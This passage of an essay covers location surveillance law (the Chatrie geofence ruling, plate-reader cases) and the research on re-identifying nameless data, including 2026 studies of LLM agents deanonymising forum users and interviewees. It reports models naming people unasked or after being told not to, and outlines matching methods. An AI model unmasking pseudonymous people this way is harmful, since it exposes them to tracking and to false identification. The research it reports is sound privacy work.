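The data came from Location History, a Google service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes to within roughly 20 metres. Google and law enforcement had agreed on a three-stage procedure. First, Google handed over the locations, without names, of all 19 phones inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. Officers then chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of movements for each, inside and outside the circle, still without names. Finally, the officers chose three phones,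 including Okello Chatrie's, and received the names, email addresses and phone numbers linked to them. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted that the police had initially wanted the fuller data and the account details for all 19, and settled for fewer only because Google insisted.

The trial judge thought the warrant was plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. On appeal, the Fourth Circuit judges split seven to seven on whether a search had taken place.

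On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that there had been a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the opinion, joined by Roberts, Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Jackson. She spent most of it comparing Google's location records with the phone company's records in *Carpenter*, and found Google's worse for privacy on every count. Google's service recorded 720 positions a day, compared with the phone company's 101, and could estimate which floor of a building a phone was on. Users also treated it as a kind of diary, to remember a restaurant or retrace a holiday.

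The government's main argument was about time. *Carpenter* involved a week and Chatrie's data covered two hours, which in its view revealed too little to matter. Kagan gave several answers:

- Two hours can be plenty. An officer can choose the two hours outside an abortion clinic, a gun show or a political rally and see who turns up.
- The amount of information has never decided whether police have searched. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only the rug has still searched the house, and the wiretap in *Katz* caught just 18 minutes of talk.
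- The officers took their two hours from a database of everything. With hindsight to guide them, they could pick exactly the hours they wanted, so the short extract was a convenience for them and no real limit on their power.
- A grace period would be unworkable. If it lasted six hours, could an officer ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30? Would state and federal investigators get six hours each?

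The last of these is Kerr's complaint almost word for word. Kerr had offered the puzzles as a reason to give up on the theory, but Kagan used them to argue for setting the threshold at zero. The government's lawyer also made a damaging concession at the hearing, accepting that following someone into a private home for two hours would "probably" be a search, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that police cannot know in advance where a phone will lead them, so what they find cannot settle whether they searched.

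On the third-party doctrine, the government pointed out that Location History was optional and that only about a third of account holders had turned it on. Kagan answered that Google prompted people repeatedly, warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" without it, and did not say how often it would record their location. Nearly everything on a smartphone, including email, requires a similar opt-in, so little would remain of people's rights if each opt-in gave them up.

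Four justices did not accept this reasoning. Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but would abandon *Katz* for a test based on property. Google's own terms called the records "your" information and let Chatrie edit or delete them, so Gorsuch reasoned that they were his "effects", which the amendment lists. Police had searched those effects by going through the records. Gorsuch also asked why an hour or two of digital tracking invades someone's privacy when an officer could tail them for just as long without a warrant, and the majority did not fully answer him. Kagan replied that the beeper in *Knotts* was crude and that the officers there had used it only on public roads.

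Alito dissented, although his own opinion in *Jones* had done the most to establish long-term tracking as a search. He thought the length of the tracking was what mattered, and that the majority had disregarded it. He compared Google to a travel agency that keeps notes on a customer's trips, and said a grand jury could always have demanded such notes. He also asked what now separates phone location data from bank records, which can show a psychiatrist's bill or a donation to a church, and on which side of the line a person's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Apple Pay locations fall. Clarence Thomas joined only Alito's argument that the Court should not have heard the case, since the good-faith ruling would probably keep Chatrie in prison anyway. Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but thought that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed movements that were public in any case.

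In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, Kerr (2026) told the justices that there was probably no search. After the decision, he called the opinion surprising and expansive, and said in Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data* that people may now have more constitutional privacy in their phones than in their homes.

### The sixteen people nobody named

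Police learned the names of three people and knew sixteen others only by codes. Ten of the sixteen appeared only in the first batch. For the other six, officers saw two hours of movement beyond the circle. Three of the nine phones in the second batch belonged to people who had travelled to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

This data was pseudonymous, though Google and the justices called it "anonymized". An officer could pick a phone from the first batch and ask for more about the same phone. Kagan did not explicitly say that police had searched the sixteen, but none of her reasons depends on a name. The records were just as precise, as retrospective and as much like a diary before Google attached the account details, and she refused to judge a search by its results. By that reasoning, officers searched all 19 people at the first stage. Gorsuch came close to saying so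 outright, since he concluded that the first stage was a search of Chatrie's data, before Google had named him.

The majority sent the question of whether the search was lawful back to the Fourth Circuit. The answer will depend largely on what the police needed probable cause to search. If it was Google's database, they had a decent case, because a robber holding a phone had very likely left a record there. If it was each person's record, they had almost nothing on most of the 19 except that they had been near a church and a credit union on a Monday afternoon. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would already have held the second and third stages unconstitutional, because the warrant set no criteria for choosing phones and so left the choice to the officers.

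Even a complete win for Chatrie would do little for the sixteen. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, and a defendant can ask a judge to exclude evidence only if police violated the defendant's own rights. Alito relied on this rule to dismiss the church inside the circle, since Chatrie had claimed no privacy there. Someone the police never charge has no trial at which to object. They could sue, but first they would have to learn that a detective had looked at where they were that afternoon, and nobody is obliged to tell them.

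### Did *Chatrie* end the mosaic theory?

For phone location data, the length of time covered no longer matters. Police who obtain even two minutes of it from a company have presumably conducted a search. If Kagan had relied only on the example of the officer and the rug, she would have ended the mosaic theory, because a single observation would either be a search or not, and adding more observations would not change that.

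But Kagan also relied on the database. In her view, even a two-hour extract is an intrusion because it comes from a record of everywhere a phone has been, and because officials who can draw on such a record hold what she called "a virtual panopticon". Her argument still rests on accumulation, though she considered all the data police could choose from, while the judges in *Maynard* considered the data police had obtained. The theory therefore remains the reason for protecting phone location and has lost only its time limit. Judges must now answer a new version of one of Kerr's questions, which is how complete a database has to be before obtaining a small piece of it counts as an intrusion.

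Alito suspected that the opinion's limits would not hold and that the only question now is whether technology lets police find people more easily than in an earlier age. That test would be roughly Bankston and Soltani's cost rule without its requirement of a tenfold difference. Trial judges have not gone that far, and their disputes have mostly been about cars.

### Plate readers, before and after

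Two residents of Norfolk, Virginia, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city in 2024 over its network of Flock cameras. Courthouse News reported that the cameras had captured Schmidt's car 475 times and Arrington's 325 times in four months of 2025. On 27 January 2026, Judge Mark Davis ruled for the city, holding that cameras that take separate pictures at separate places cannot track the whole of a person's movements. He added that nobody can predict how police surveillance will evolve with artificial intelligence, and that the law has to stay nimble. The Institute for Justice's *Federal Court Upholds Norfolk's 176 Flock Cameras as Constitutional* (2026), from the law firm that represents the residents, emphasises Davis's warning that more cameras could "tip" the balance. In 2020, Massachusetts's highest court had similarly found that four cameras on two bridges were too few to amount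 to a search, but thought that enough cameras would.

The residents appealed. Their lawyers, Soyfer and Frommer (2026), filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* on 13 April, about eleven weeks before *Chatrie*, and supporters filed briefs a week later. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) relies on how much the technology can do. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argued that police can combine plate records with other data to infer who people are, which is very close to the reasoning about Baltimore's dots. In October 2026 the appeal was still pending before the Fourth Circuit, which decided the Baltimore case and divided evenly over *Chatrie*.

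Trial judges elsewhere have already had to apply *Chatrie* to plate readers, and they disagree. In *United States v. Riley*, police investigating two kidnappings obtained four photographs of the defendant's whereabouts from each of two cities. In September, a federal judge in the Central District of California found that this fell far short of a detailed log. In Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026), Kerr called it the first such ruling since *Chatrie* that he knew of.

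Judge Sara Hill reached the opposite result on 1 October in *United States v. Kyle*, excluding a large amount of methamphetamine from the trial. Freddie Alaniz, a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, had looked up Melisa Kyle's car because it had California plates. According to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026), he typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons before he had seen any violation. Flock returned a month of history, with more than fifty sightings in several states. Alaniz then stopped the car, questioned Kyle about her travels and found the drugs. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Hill's answer to the argument about public roads, that "cell phones also move in public places".

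The day after Hill's decision, a California judge dismissed a state constitutional challenge to San Jose's cameras. In November, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, refused to follow Hill. According to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026), Lewis relied on the older rule that a driver on a public road has no reasonable expectation of privacy in going from one place to another.

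| Case | Records in dispute | Average per day | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* | Phone masts | 101 | Yes |
| *Chatrie* | Google Location History | 720 | Yes |
| Norfolk | Plate readers, Schmidt's car | about 4 | No |
| *Kyle* | Plate readers, one month, several states | about 2 | Yes |
| *Riley* | Plate readers, eight photographs | too few to average | No |

Hill found a search even though the record contained fewer sightings per day than the one Davis had allowed, so the number of sightings cannot explain why they disagreed. Davis had asked how much of a person's life Norfolk's cameras could reconstruct. Hill was more troubled that one deputy with a hunch could look up a month of a stranger's movements in a national system that records every passing car.

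Both sides can quote Kagan. She wrote that the restriction to public roads was crucial in *Knotts*, which helps Lewis because plate readers capture cars only there. But she also endorsed the view of the five justices in *Jones* that long tracking of a car is a search, and that car was on public roads too. The natural reading is that a long enough series of sightings is a search, though a few are not. If so, the mosaic theory, including its time threshold, remains viable for vehicles, and all of Kerr's questions still apply.

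Tokson (2026) argues in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that recent cases suggest the practice is unconstitutional. Jacob Sullum of Reason is more cautious, noting that challenges to plate readers have failed almost everywhere. Sullum is right about the count, and Hill's decision binds no other judge. An appeals court could change that quickly. The Eleventh Circuit, whose rulings bind Lewis, heard arguments on the question in July and had not ruled by mid-September.

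None of these cases involved software like Track, which follows people by their clothes and build. Davis's reasoning would seem to protect it, because street cameras also take separate pictures in separate places. But Track is designed to join those pictures, and once a program does so routinely, a judge who looks only at the individual cameras ignores the part of the system that traces a person's path.

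### Data that police buy, and data that companies keep

An agency that wants phone locations can sometimes buy them from data brokers, with an advertising identifier instead of a name. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 that the Department of Homeland Security had bought access to such data for immigration enforcement. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercially available data. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act to stop such purchases, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

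*Chatrie* did not settle whether buying location data is a search, since police there had compelled Google to hand over its records. Kagan wrote that police intrude when they "demand" location records. A buyer demands nothing, and an agency can fairly say that it bought only what any advertiser could have bought. But she also wrote that a search occurred when officers "gained access", and that users do not truly share their movements by using an app. If so, it is hard to see why users should lose their expectation of privacy when the police pay. Gorsuch's approach may protect users less than hers, because he relied on Google's promise to guard the data against unauthorised disclosure, and an app whose terms permit sale has made no such promise.

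The Fourth Amendment binds only the government and those who act on its behalf, so a shop that tracks customers between its branches, or a broker that maps a clinic's visitors, cannot violate it. It did not prevent Google from using Chatrie's location data for advertising during the years he spent challenging police access to that data.

A company can also remove the problem on its own. In July 2025, nearly a year before the ruling, Google moved Location History from its servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Alito cited this as a reason not to hear the case. Police had also sent geofence warrants to Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber, and no constitutional rule prevents Google or any of those companies from building another such database for its own use.

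## Can data without names be traced back to people?

The police in *Chatrie* learned the name behind a code by asking Google, which had the account records. Someone who buys nameless data from a broker, or steals it, has to find the name elsewhere. This re-identification requires a record that is unique or nearly unique, because a description that fits forty people doesn't single out any of them. It also requires *auxiliary data*, outside information such as a voter list or a public profile that ties the same description to a name.

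Many records that include identifying details still can't be matched to a name. Computer scientist Latanya Sweeney and her team looked at 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project who had shared their DNA without their names. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), about 579 of them had listed their birth date, sex and ZIP code (US postcode). Sweeney used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 of the 579, and the project confirmed 97% of those names, allowing for nicknames. She could not name the other 338.

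### Birth date, sex and ZIP code

In 1997, Sweeney identified the records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, in hospital data that had been stripped of names for statistical use. She matched the data to the Cambridge voter list, which she bought for twenty dollars and which gave each voter's name, address, birth date, sex and ZIP code. Two sexes, five ZIP codes and a century of birth dates made 365,000 possible combinations for 54,805 voters, so most voters were likely to have a unique one.

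Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used summaries of the 1990 census to estimate that 87% of Americans likely had a unique combination of birth date, sex and ZIP code. Replacing the ZIP code with the town lowered the share to 53%, and replacing it with the county lowered it to 18%.

A simple calculation reproduces the 87%. Suppose a ZIP code has 10,000 residents, half of them women, with birth dates spread evenly over a century. The chance that none of the other 4,999 women shares a given woman's birth date is (1 − 1/36,500)^4,999, or 87%. American Scientist (2014) gets the same share from a rough calculation but notes that the real one is lower, because people in large age groups and populous areas are harder to single out.

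Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the analysis and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not fully explain the gap from the earlier estimate but suspected the 1990 data, since the only file searchable by ZIP code was a sample that grouped ages into five-year bands. Golle's estimate is better documented. At 63%, about 365 of the 579 genome volunteers would have been unique, well above the 241 whom Sweeney named.

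### Hiding in a group

Golle also found that people are much harder to identify when a form asks for their year of birth instead of the full date. The answers then single out only 0.2% of people, and the median American under fifty is in a group of about 200 with the same answers. Golle suggests that people willing to lie claim to be a 21-year-old man from Camp Pendleton, California, a description that fits 4,099 others.

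*K-anonymity* replaces this vagueness with a rule. The publisher of a table lists the columns an outsider might already know, which Sweeney calls a *quasi-identifier*, and blurs their values until every combination appears in at least *k* rows. The six rows below come from an example in her paper, with a column added for the blurred date.

| Race | Sex | ZIP code | Full birth date | Birth year only | Medical problem |
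|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | M | 02139 | 13 August 1964 | 1964 | Obesity |
| White | M | 02139 | 5 May 1964 | 1964 | Shortness of breath |
| Black | F | 02138 | 23 October 1965 | 1965 | High blood pressure |
| Black | F | 02138 | 24 August 1965 | 1965 | High blood pressure |
| White | M | 02138 | 13 February 1967 | 1967 | Chest pain |
| White | M | 02138 | 21 March 1967 | 1967 | Chest pain |

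If the publisher releases full birth dates, every row is unique, and someone may be able to match it to a name on a voter list. If the publisher releases only birth years, the table is 2-anonymous, since each combination of race, sex, ZIP code and year appears twice. Someone who knows that a certain white man from 02139, born in 1964, is in the table cannot tell whether he is obese or short of breath.

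A colleague of the Black woman born in August 1965 can still learn that she has high blood pressure without working out which row is hers, because both women who fit her description have it. A larger *k*, the minimum number of people who share each description, would not rule this out, since fifty people can also share a diagnosis. A publisher can require several different diagnoses in each group, but will usually have to make the other columns less precise.

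K-anonymity also depends on correctly guessing which columns an outsider might know. This is feasible for a hospital table with a few demographic columns, but nearly impossible for a record of what someone watched, bought or searched for over several years, because a friend might remember any entry.

### Film ratings and phone masts

Netflix published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers, less than an eighth of its total, for a contest to improve its recommendations. It had removed their names. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) treated every rating as a possible clue to a subscriber's identity. Knowing that someone has seen a blockbuster hardly narrows the search, but most entries in such a dataset concern less popular titles, so nearly everyone's list contains something unusual. For the vast majority of subscribers, no other record in the dataset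 was even similar.

"Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets" (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) describes a way to find a person's record in anonymized Netflix data using a few ratings that an attacker already knows. The method scores every record against those ratings, gives more weight to rare films, and accepts the best match only if it scores well above the second best. Two to eight ratings were generally enough, and the dates could be two weeks off and some of the ratings wrong. Using public reviews on the Internet Movie Database, Narayanan and Shmatikov found the Netflix records of known users, including signs of their politics.

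Phone location is also distinctive. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied fifteen months of location records for 1.5 million phone users. Each record showed the nearest mast and the hour. They picked records at random from a person's history and counted how many other people matched all of them. Four records were enough to single out 95% of the users.

People are only slightly harder to single out in a larger population. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* examined three months of records for a million people and found that three points singled out 98% of a sample of 100,000 and 93% of the full million, though two points singled out only 69% of the million. The results depend on how people use their phones. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that in Shenzhen, China, four points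 singled out nearly 75%, with a ceiling near 80%.

The phone studies measured whether one person's location trail could be singled out from others, without naming anyone. They suggest that an outsider who knew four places a person had been, and when, could usually pick that person's trail from a million others. A few photographs posted online with dates and places might supply those four points, but the researchers did not test how often they do.

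### How sure can anyone be of a match?

Suppose an insurer publishes nameless records of 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers, and an employer finds exactly one that fits John Doe's birth date, sex and ZIP code. The insurer can reply that the record may be someone else's, because Doe may be among the 99,000 customers it left out. Several statisticians have argued that publishing only a sample gives everyone in it plausible deniability. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, use the example to ask how strong that deniability is.

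Their model learns from the sample how common each value is and how the values go together, and then estimates the chance that a random person has a given combination. Multiplied by the size of the population, this gives the number of other people expected to share it, λ. The chance that the record is unique is then about e^(−λ), and the chance that a match is correct is about

(1 − e^(−λ)) / λ

A match is always more likely to be right than the person is to be unique, because a match can be right by luck even if two people fit. For Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code, λ is about 0.54, so he had a 58% chance of being unique and Sweeney's match had a 77% chance of being right. If the hospital data had also shown that he had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%.

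The model remained accurate when Rocher and colleagues trained it on 1% of a population and tested it on people it had not seen. Across five collections of census and survey data, about 7% of the records it rated as more than 95% likely to be unique were not unique. People can still deny that a matching record is theirs, but anyone can calculate how plausible that denial is, and it is often not very plausible.

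"Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models" estimates that fifteen demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique, and its abstract extends the figure to all Americans. The figure comes from a model, not a count of people traced. To trace anyone, an attacker would also need a named source listing the same fifteen facts. But nameless records can easily contain that many attributes. The data broker Experian, for example, sold a dataset on 120 million Americans with 248 attributes per household.

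### From a small test to a whole population

Most identification methods, including camera software, are known for their results in small tests and become less accurate as the number of people grows. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) offer a way to predict this decline in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*.

They call the share of people a method matches correctly its *correctness*, which for camera software is the same as rank-1 accuracy. In the simplest case, where four people look identical in the data, each has a 25% chance of a correct match. Correctness among *n* people is therefore the average of one divided by the size of each person's group:

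κ(n) = (1/n) Σ 1/|S(x)|

where S(x) is the group of people who look the same as person x. The law describes how κ falls as *n* grows, using just two numbers. One is the *entropy* of the data, or how many bits of information the details carry on average. The other is the heaviness of the tail, which reflects how far the population splits into a few large groups and a great many tiny ones.

The popular rule of thumb that 33 bits of information will identify anybody on Earth (2^33 is about 8.6 billion) assumes that the details spread people out evenly. They rarely do, and according to a scaling law for identification methods, a method with 40 bits could match anywhere from 45% to 99% of humanity, depending on the tail of the distribution.

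A scaling law can forecast how often a technique will identify the right person as the population grows. It fits 476 curves from census data, phone records, shopping baskets, faces and writing. Given results from a tenth of a population, its forecast for the whole population is typically within about five percentage points for exact demographic matches and about ten for machine-learning methods. A technique that identifies 99% of 100 people and 80% of 1,000 should identify about 21% of 10,000. Facial recognition holds up much better, and the law forecasts that a Google system would identify the right person from one photograph 62% of the time among a world population of 7.5 billion.

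That last number is uncertain because the system's results only go up to a million faces, and the forecast extrapolates them more than seven thousandfold. When Rocher and colleagues tested thousandfold extrapolations for machine-learning methods, the typical error was 23 points.

A program that recognised authors by their writing style worked among a few hundred candidates, but its accuracy fell quickly once there were more than about a thousand. Language models can also use what people write about, so this limit is less reassuring for people who post under pseudonyms than it looked in early 2025.

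### Language models and online pseudonyms

The Netflix method needs structured data, with films, star ratings and dates in separate columns. Forum users write free text, and one person's complaint about a commute, mention of a thesis and fondness for a programming language may appear in posts years apart. An investigator could always have pieced these remarks together, but only for a target who justified the time. Pseudonyms gave people practical obscurity because identifying them took so much work.

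Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how much of the work of identifying people language models can now do. To check the answers without exposing anyone who wanted to stay anonymous, they began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. Software removed names, links and account handles, and then an AI agent with web search tried to identify each user. It correctly identified 226.

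The agent correctly named 67% of all targets (its *recall*), and 90% of the answers it gave were right (its *precision*). It named 25 wrong people and declined to answer for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall was between 25% and 52%, and precision between 72% and 90%.

Identification by web search is hard to study because nobody knows how many people the agent is choosing among. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built closed tests, in which software tried to match accounts to a fixed set of candidates. Language models summarised the accounts, compared the summaries, and either chose a match or abstained, with a confidence score. The table gives the models' recall with the confidence threshold set so that 99% of matches were right, alongside that of a method adapted from the Netflix study.

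| What had to be matched | Candidates | Language models | Netflix-style method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit users' posts in a general film forum to their posts in specialist ones | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit users' older comments to their newer ones, a year or more apart | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |

The film test was designed to be hard. The software had only opinions about films to work with, and almost half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. Users who had mentioned more films in both places were much easier to match. With precision relaxed to 90%, the software matched 3.1% of users with one shared film and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

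The share of LinkedIn profiles that the models matched to the right Hacker News account (recall) fell slowly as the number of candidate accounts grew. At 90% precision, recall was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million, but nobody has run a test that large. The results are less consistent at 99% precision, where recall for the full collection was 45.1% in the main comparison and 33.0% in the test of collection size.

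These tests are also generous, in that every account had a true match waiting in the collection. Real searches are mostly for people who are not there. The paper addresses this with a formula. Let π be the share of accounts that have a match at all. Then

precision = π·T / (π·T + π·F + (1 − π)·P)

where T is the share of matchable accounts that the software matches correctly, F is the share it matches to the wrong person, and P is the share of unmatchable accounts for which it names somebody anyway. From this Lermen and colleagues conclude that even if only one account in 10,000 has a match, the software would still find at least 9% of the matchable ones at 90% precision.

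This figure has the weakest support of any in the paper. To keep 90% precision under those conditions, the software could wrongly name someone for only about one in a million accounts that have no true match, but the researchers tested only 5,000 such accounts. A single false match among them would have cut precision to about 4%. According to the paper, results vary widely when matches are this rare. The share of false accusations is still unknown for an attacker who searches a whole platform hoping to identify a few people.

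### The same tests on other material

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) revisited the old cases with AI agents. They drew pools of 1,000 Netflix users and gave each agent a few of one user's ratings, with the stars and dates slightly altered. With only two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% for the 2008 method and 53% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all three scored 97% or more, so GPT-5's advantage came when there were few ratings to match.

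The researchers also chose 40 especially revealing search histories from the logs AOL published in 2006 and gave them to an agent with web access. It produced ten names that they could corroborate from public evidence. In a separate test, they asked Claude 4.5 to do an ordinary analysis of files about unnamed people, without asking it to identify anyone. It linked the files to the right person in 16 of 20 cases.

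Interviews have had the most attention. Anthropic had published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li identified 6 of 24 scientists by matching the specific projects they described to papers. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists and, by their own judgment, named 9 correctly and 2 incorrectly. Both studies used the interviews most likely to reveal who the interviewee was. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, examined all 1,250 and could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%.

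Only Anthropic and the interviewees can know for certain whether these identifications are correct, so Wen and Li built a test with known answers. They took 822 people who had introduced themselves in a Reddit forum for question-and-answer sessions, gathered facts from the web pages those people linked to, and had a language model write an interview with each person. Thirty human judges could not tell these interviews from the real ones. The five strongest set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the subjects.

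Three of the models could also name 15% to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training. When the six best set-ups with search kept only their confident answers, 89% to 97% of those answers were right, so an attacker can use the software's confidence to separate good guesses from bad ones.

### Defences

Wen and Li then tried to protect 143 interviews that at least one model had traced to a person. They altered the text or the instructions and reran twelve set-ups.

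| Protection | Average share of interviewees correctly named |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Software masks names, places and similar terms | 62.0% |
| Masking plus paraphrase | 45.9% |
| A small model, trained on earlier attacks, removes telling passages | 35.1% |
| False details replace true ones | 34.2% |
| Instruction to the AI not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

Masking names is the usual practice for published text, but at least one model could still name 85.3% of the interviewees after masking. The clues are in ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and a number of years, which masking software is not designed to catch. Adding false details works better, though several models noticed the contradictions and attributed them to transcript errors. The false details also make the text useless to anyone who wants to learn something true from it.

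Telling the model to respect privacy helped most on average, but the effect varied from two set-ups that obeyed completely to one that still named almost everyone it had named before. Among the answers that withheld the name, 37% came after the model had already found it, and 58% described the person in some detail. The instruction also gives no protection against an attacker who writes their own instructions. Several of the strongest models in the test are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Lermen and colleagues are also pessimistic about AI companies policing misuse, because each part of their own method looks like harmless summarising or ranking.

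Better rewriting may still protect some datasets from re-identification. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li and Li, 2026) describes AURA, a system that hides risky passages, rebuilds the text around them, and checks each version for lost meaning and against a simulated attacker. Among methods that do not use differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a published result), AURA had the fewest re-identifications against each of three attacking models. At a similar level of protection, it kept more useful context than an earlier language-model method.

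### The sceptics' case

People have questioned the risk of re-identification for as long as researchers have studied it. In 2011 the law professor Jane Yakowitz argued that the danger of public research data was largely theoretical, while its benefits were real. That year Khaled El Emam and colleagues reviewed fourteen known attacks and found that only two involved data prepared to recognised standards. Of those two, the attack on health data re-identified 0.013% of records. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, said in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* that Sweeney's genome study should not count as an indictment of de-identification.

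Researchers in this tradition prefer to simulate an attack. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data*, for instance, ran 10,000 simulated attacks on insurance claims prepared for a public contest, assuming the attacker did not know whether the target was in the data. Some attacks that seem promising work poorly. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* matched photographs to DNA by predicting visible traits and found the average risk "low in practice". Matching was still fairly poor when it used the true traits instead of predicted ones.

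Sceptics are right that being unique is not the same as being named, and their objection still applies to the phone studies and the 99.98% estimate. It does not apply to the 2026 experiments, which counted correct names, but those experiments confirm that finding the name is the hard part. In Wen and Li's test, once a page about the right person turned up in the search results, the models named that person 91% of the time. Even the best model found such a page for only 53% of subjects, though all of them had web pages about themselves. Someone with almost no public presence remains hard to name, however unusual their record.

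The rarity of real attacks is less reassuring than it used to be. Journalists identified politicians in the nameless browsing histories of three million Germans in 2016, and researchers traced people in Australian health records six weeks after the government published them. Both were demonstrations, as are the 2026 papers, which do not show that criminals or governments are doing this on a large scale. Still, a blackmailer has no reason to publish results, and the main reason to expect few attacks was their cost. An attack now costs a few dollars per target, so that reason has mostly gone, at least for people who write a lot online.

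The strongest objection is that researchers' test cases make the method look more effective than it is. Lermen and colleagues concede that people who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are easier to find than people who are trying to hide. Wen and Li's results show how large the effect may be: they identified 48% of subjects who had introduced themselves on Reddit, but only 3.4% of real interviewees. Part of that gap arose because they searched the real interviews with a smaller model and could count only matches they could verify. The likely rate for ordinary text without names is therefore closer to a few percent than to half, and higher for people with distinctive jobs and public work.

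A few percent is still a lot of people on a platform with millions of users, and those people don't know they can be identified. Rocher and colleagues point out that a low average risk does little to protect outliers. Wrong identifications also do damage. When Wen and Li's models had the right person in their search results but chose wrongly, they named another real person four times out of five.

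None of these experiments used camera footage, so they offer little direct evidence about the passenger in the green parka. The phone studies come closest, suggesting that a handful of sightings at known times would usually fit only one person in a city. Naming that person would take more information, such as the address where their path ends each night or the result of the face search that Veritone recommends as the next step.

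## Can people be harmed while they stay anonymous?

Suppose nobody learns the name of the passenger in the green parka. The police keep the passenger's path on a server under a number, and nobody runs a face search or checks where the path ends each night. Whether the passenger still has grounds for complaint depends partly on what counts as harm.

If an officer spots a passenger's parka on a screen and holds them for twenty minutes, making them miss a job interview, the officer has harmed them. *Privacy Harms*, by Citron and Solove, draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined harm as a setback to someone's interests. His test is whether the person is worse off than they would otherwise have been. If a record of the passenger's path stays on the server, where a corrupt officer might one day use it to follow them home, the passenger faces a risk of harm. If a bored officer replays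 the path for amusement, tells nobody and deletes it, many people would say the officer wronged the passenger, even though the passenger is no worse off.

### Two accounts of privacy harm

In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2010), the law scholar Ryan Calo sorts nearly all privacy harms into two kinds. *Subjective* harm is the unwanted perception of being observed, which covers anxiety, embarrassment and fear. *Objective* harm is the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against that person. Calo compares subjective harm to assault, which in law is the anticipation of a blow, and objective harm to battery, which is the blow.

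Neither of Calo's definitions of privacy harm, subjective or objective, requires the person to be named. Unease about being followed by a camera is a subjective harm, and a shop turning someone away because a system matched their coat is an objective one. Calo also argues that harm can occur without a human watching.

Calo also does not count risks as privacy harms, and he separates harm from violation. In his account, a man with paranoid delusions of surveillance suffers a privacy harm that nobody inflicted, and Calo questions whether a Peeping Tom whom nobody ever notices causes any. By that reasoning, the bored officer violated the passenger's privacy without harming them. Calo warns, too, that a court can treat a case as a privacy case when something else is at stake. If a platform doesn't show a job advert to women, the more basic complaint is probably about equality.

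Law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove define harm more broadly, listing seven types. A person can suffer most of them without being named.

| Type of harm | How it could reach an unnamed person |
|---|---|
| Physical | A stranger uses nameless travel data to find a child who rides alone |
| Economic | A shop shows a higher price to one browser |
| Reputational | A guard stops a regular customer in front of the neighbours |
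| Psychological | Someone feels watched on every journey |
| Autonomy | A site times its adverts for when a visitor seems weakest |
| Discrimination | A platform withholds a housing advert from one group |
| Relationship | Adverts on a shared tablet reveal a pregnancy to the family |

Anonymity protects people fairly well against reputational and relationship harms, because those harms depend on other people who know the victim. It protects them much less against other kinds of harm, which require only some way to reach a person's body, screen or money.

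### Is it enough to be singled out?

In 2016 the Dutch legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that a company can target a person if it can single them out with a cookie. Johnston (2020) developed a similar argument in *Individuation*. She uses "individuation" to mean singling someone out, even when nobody could ever learn who they are.

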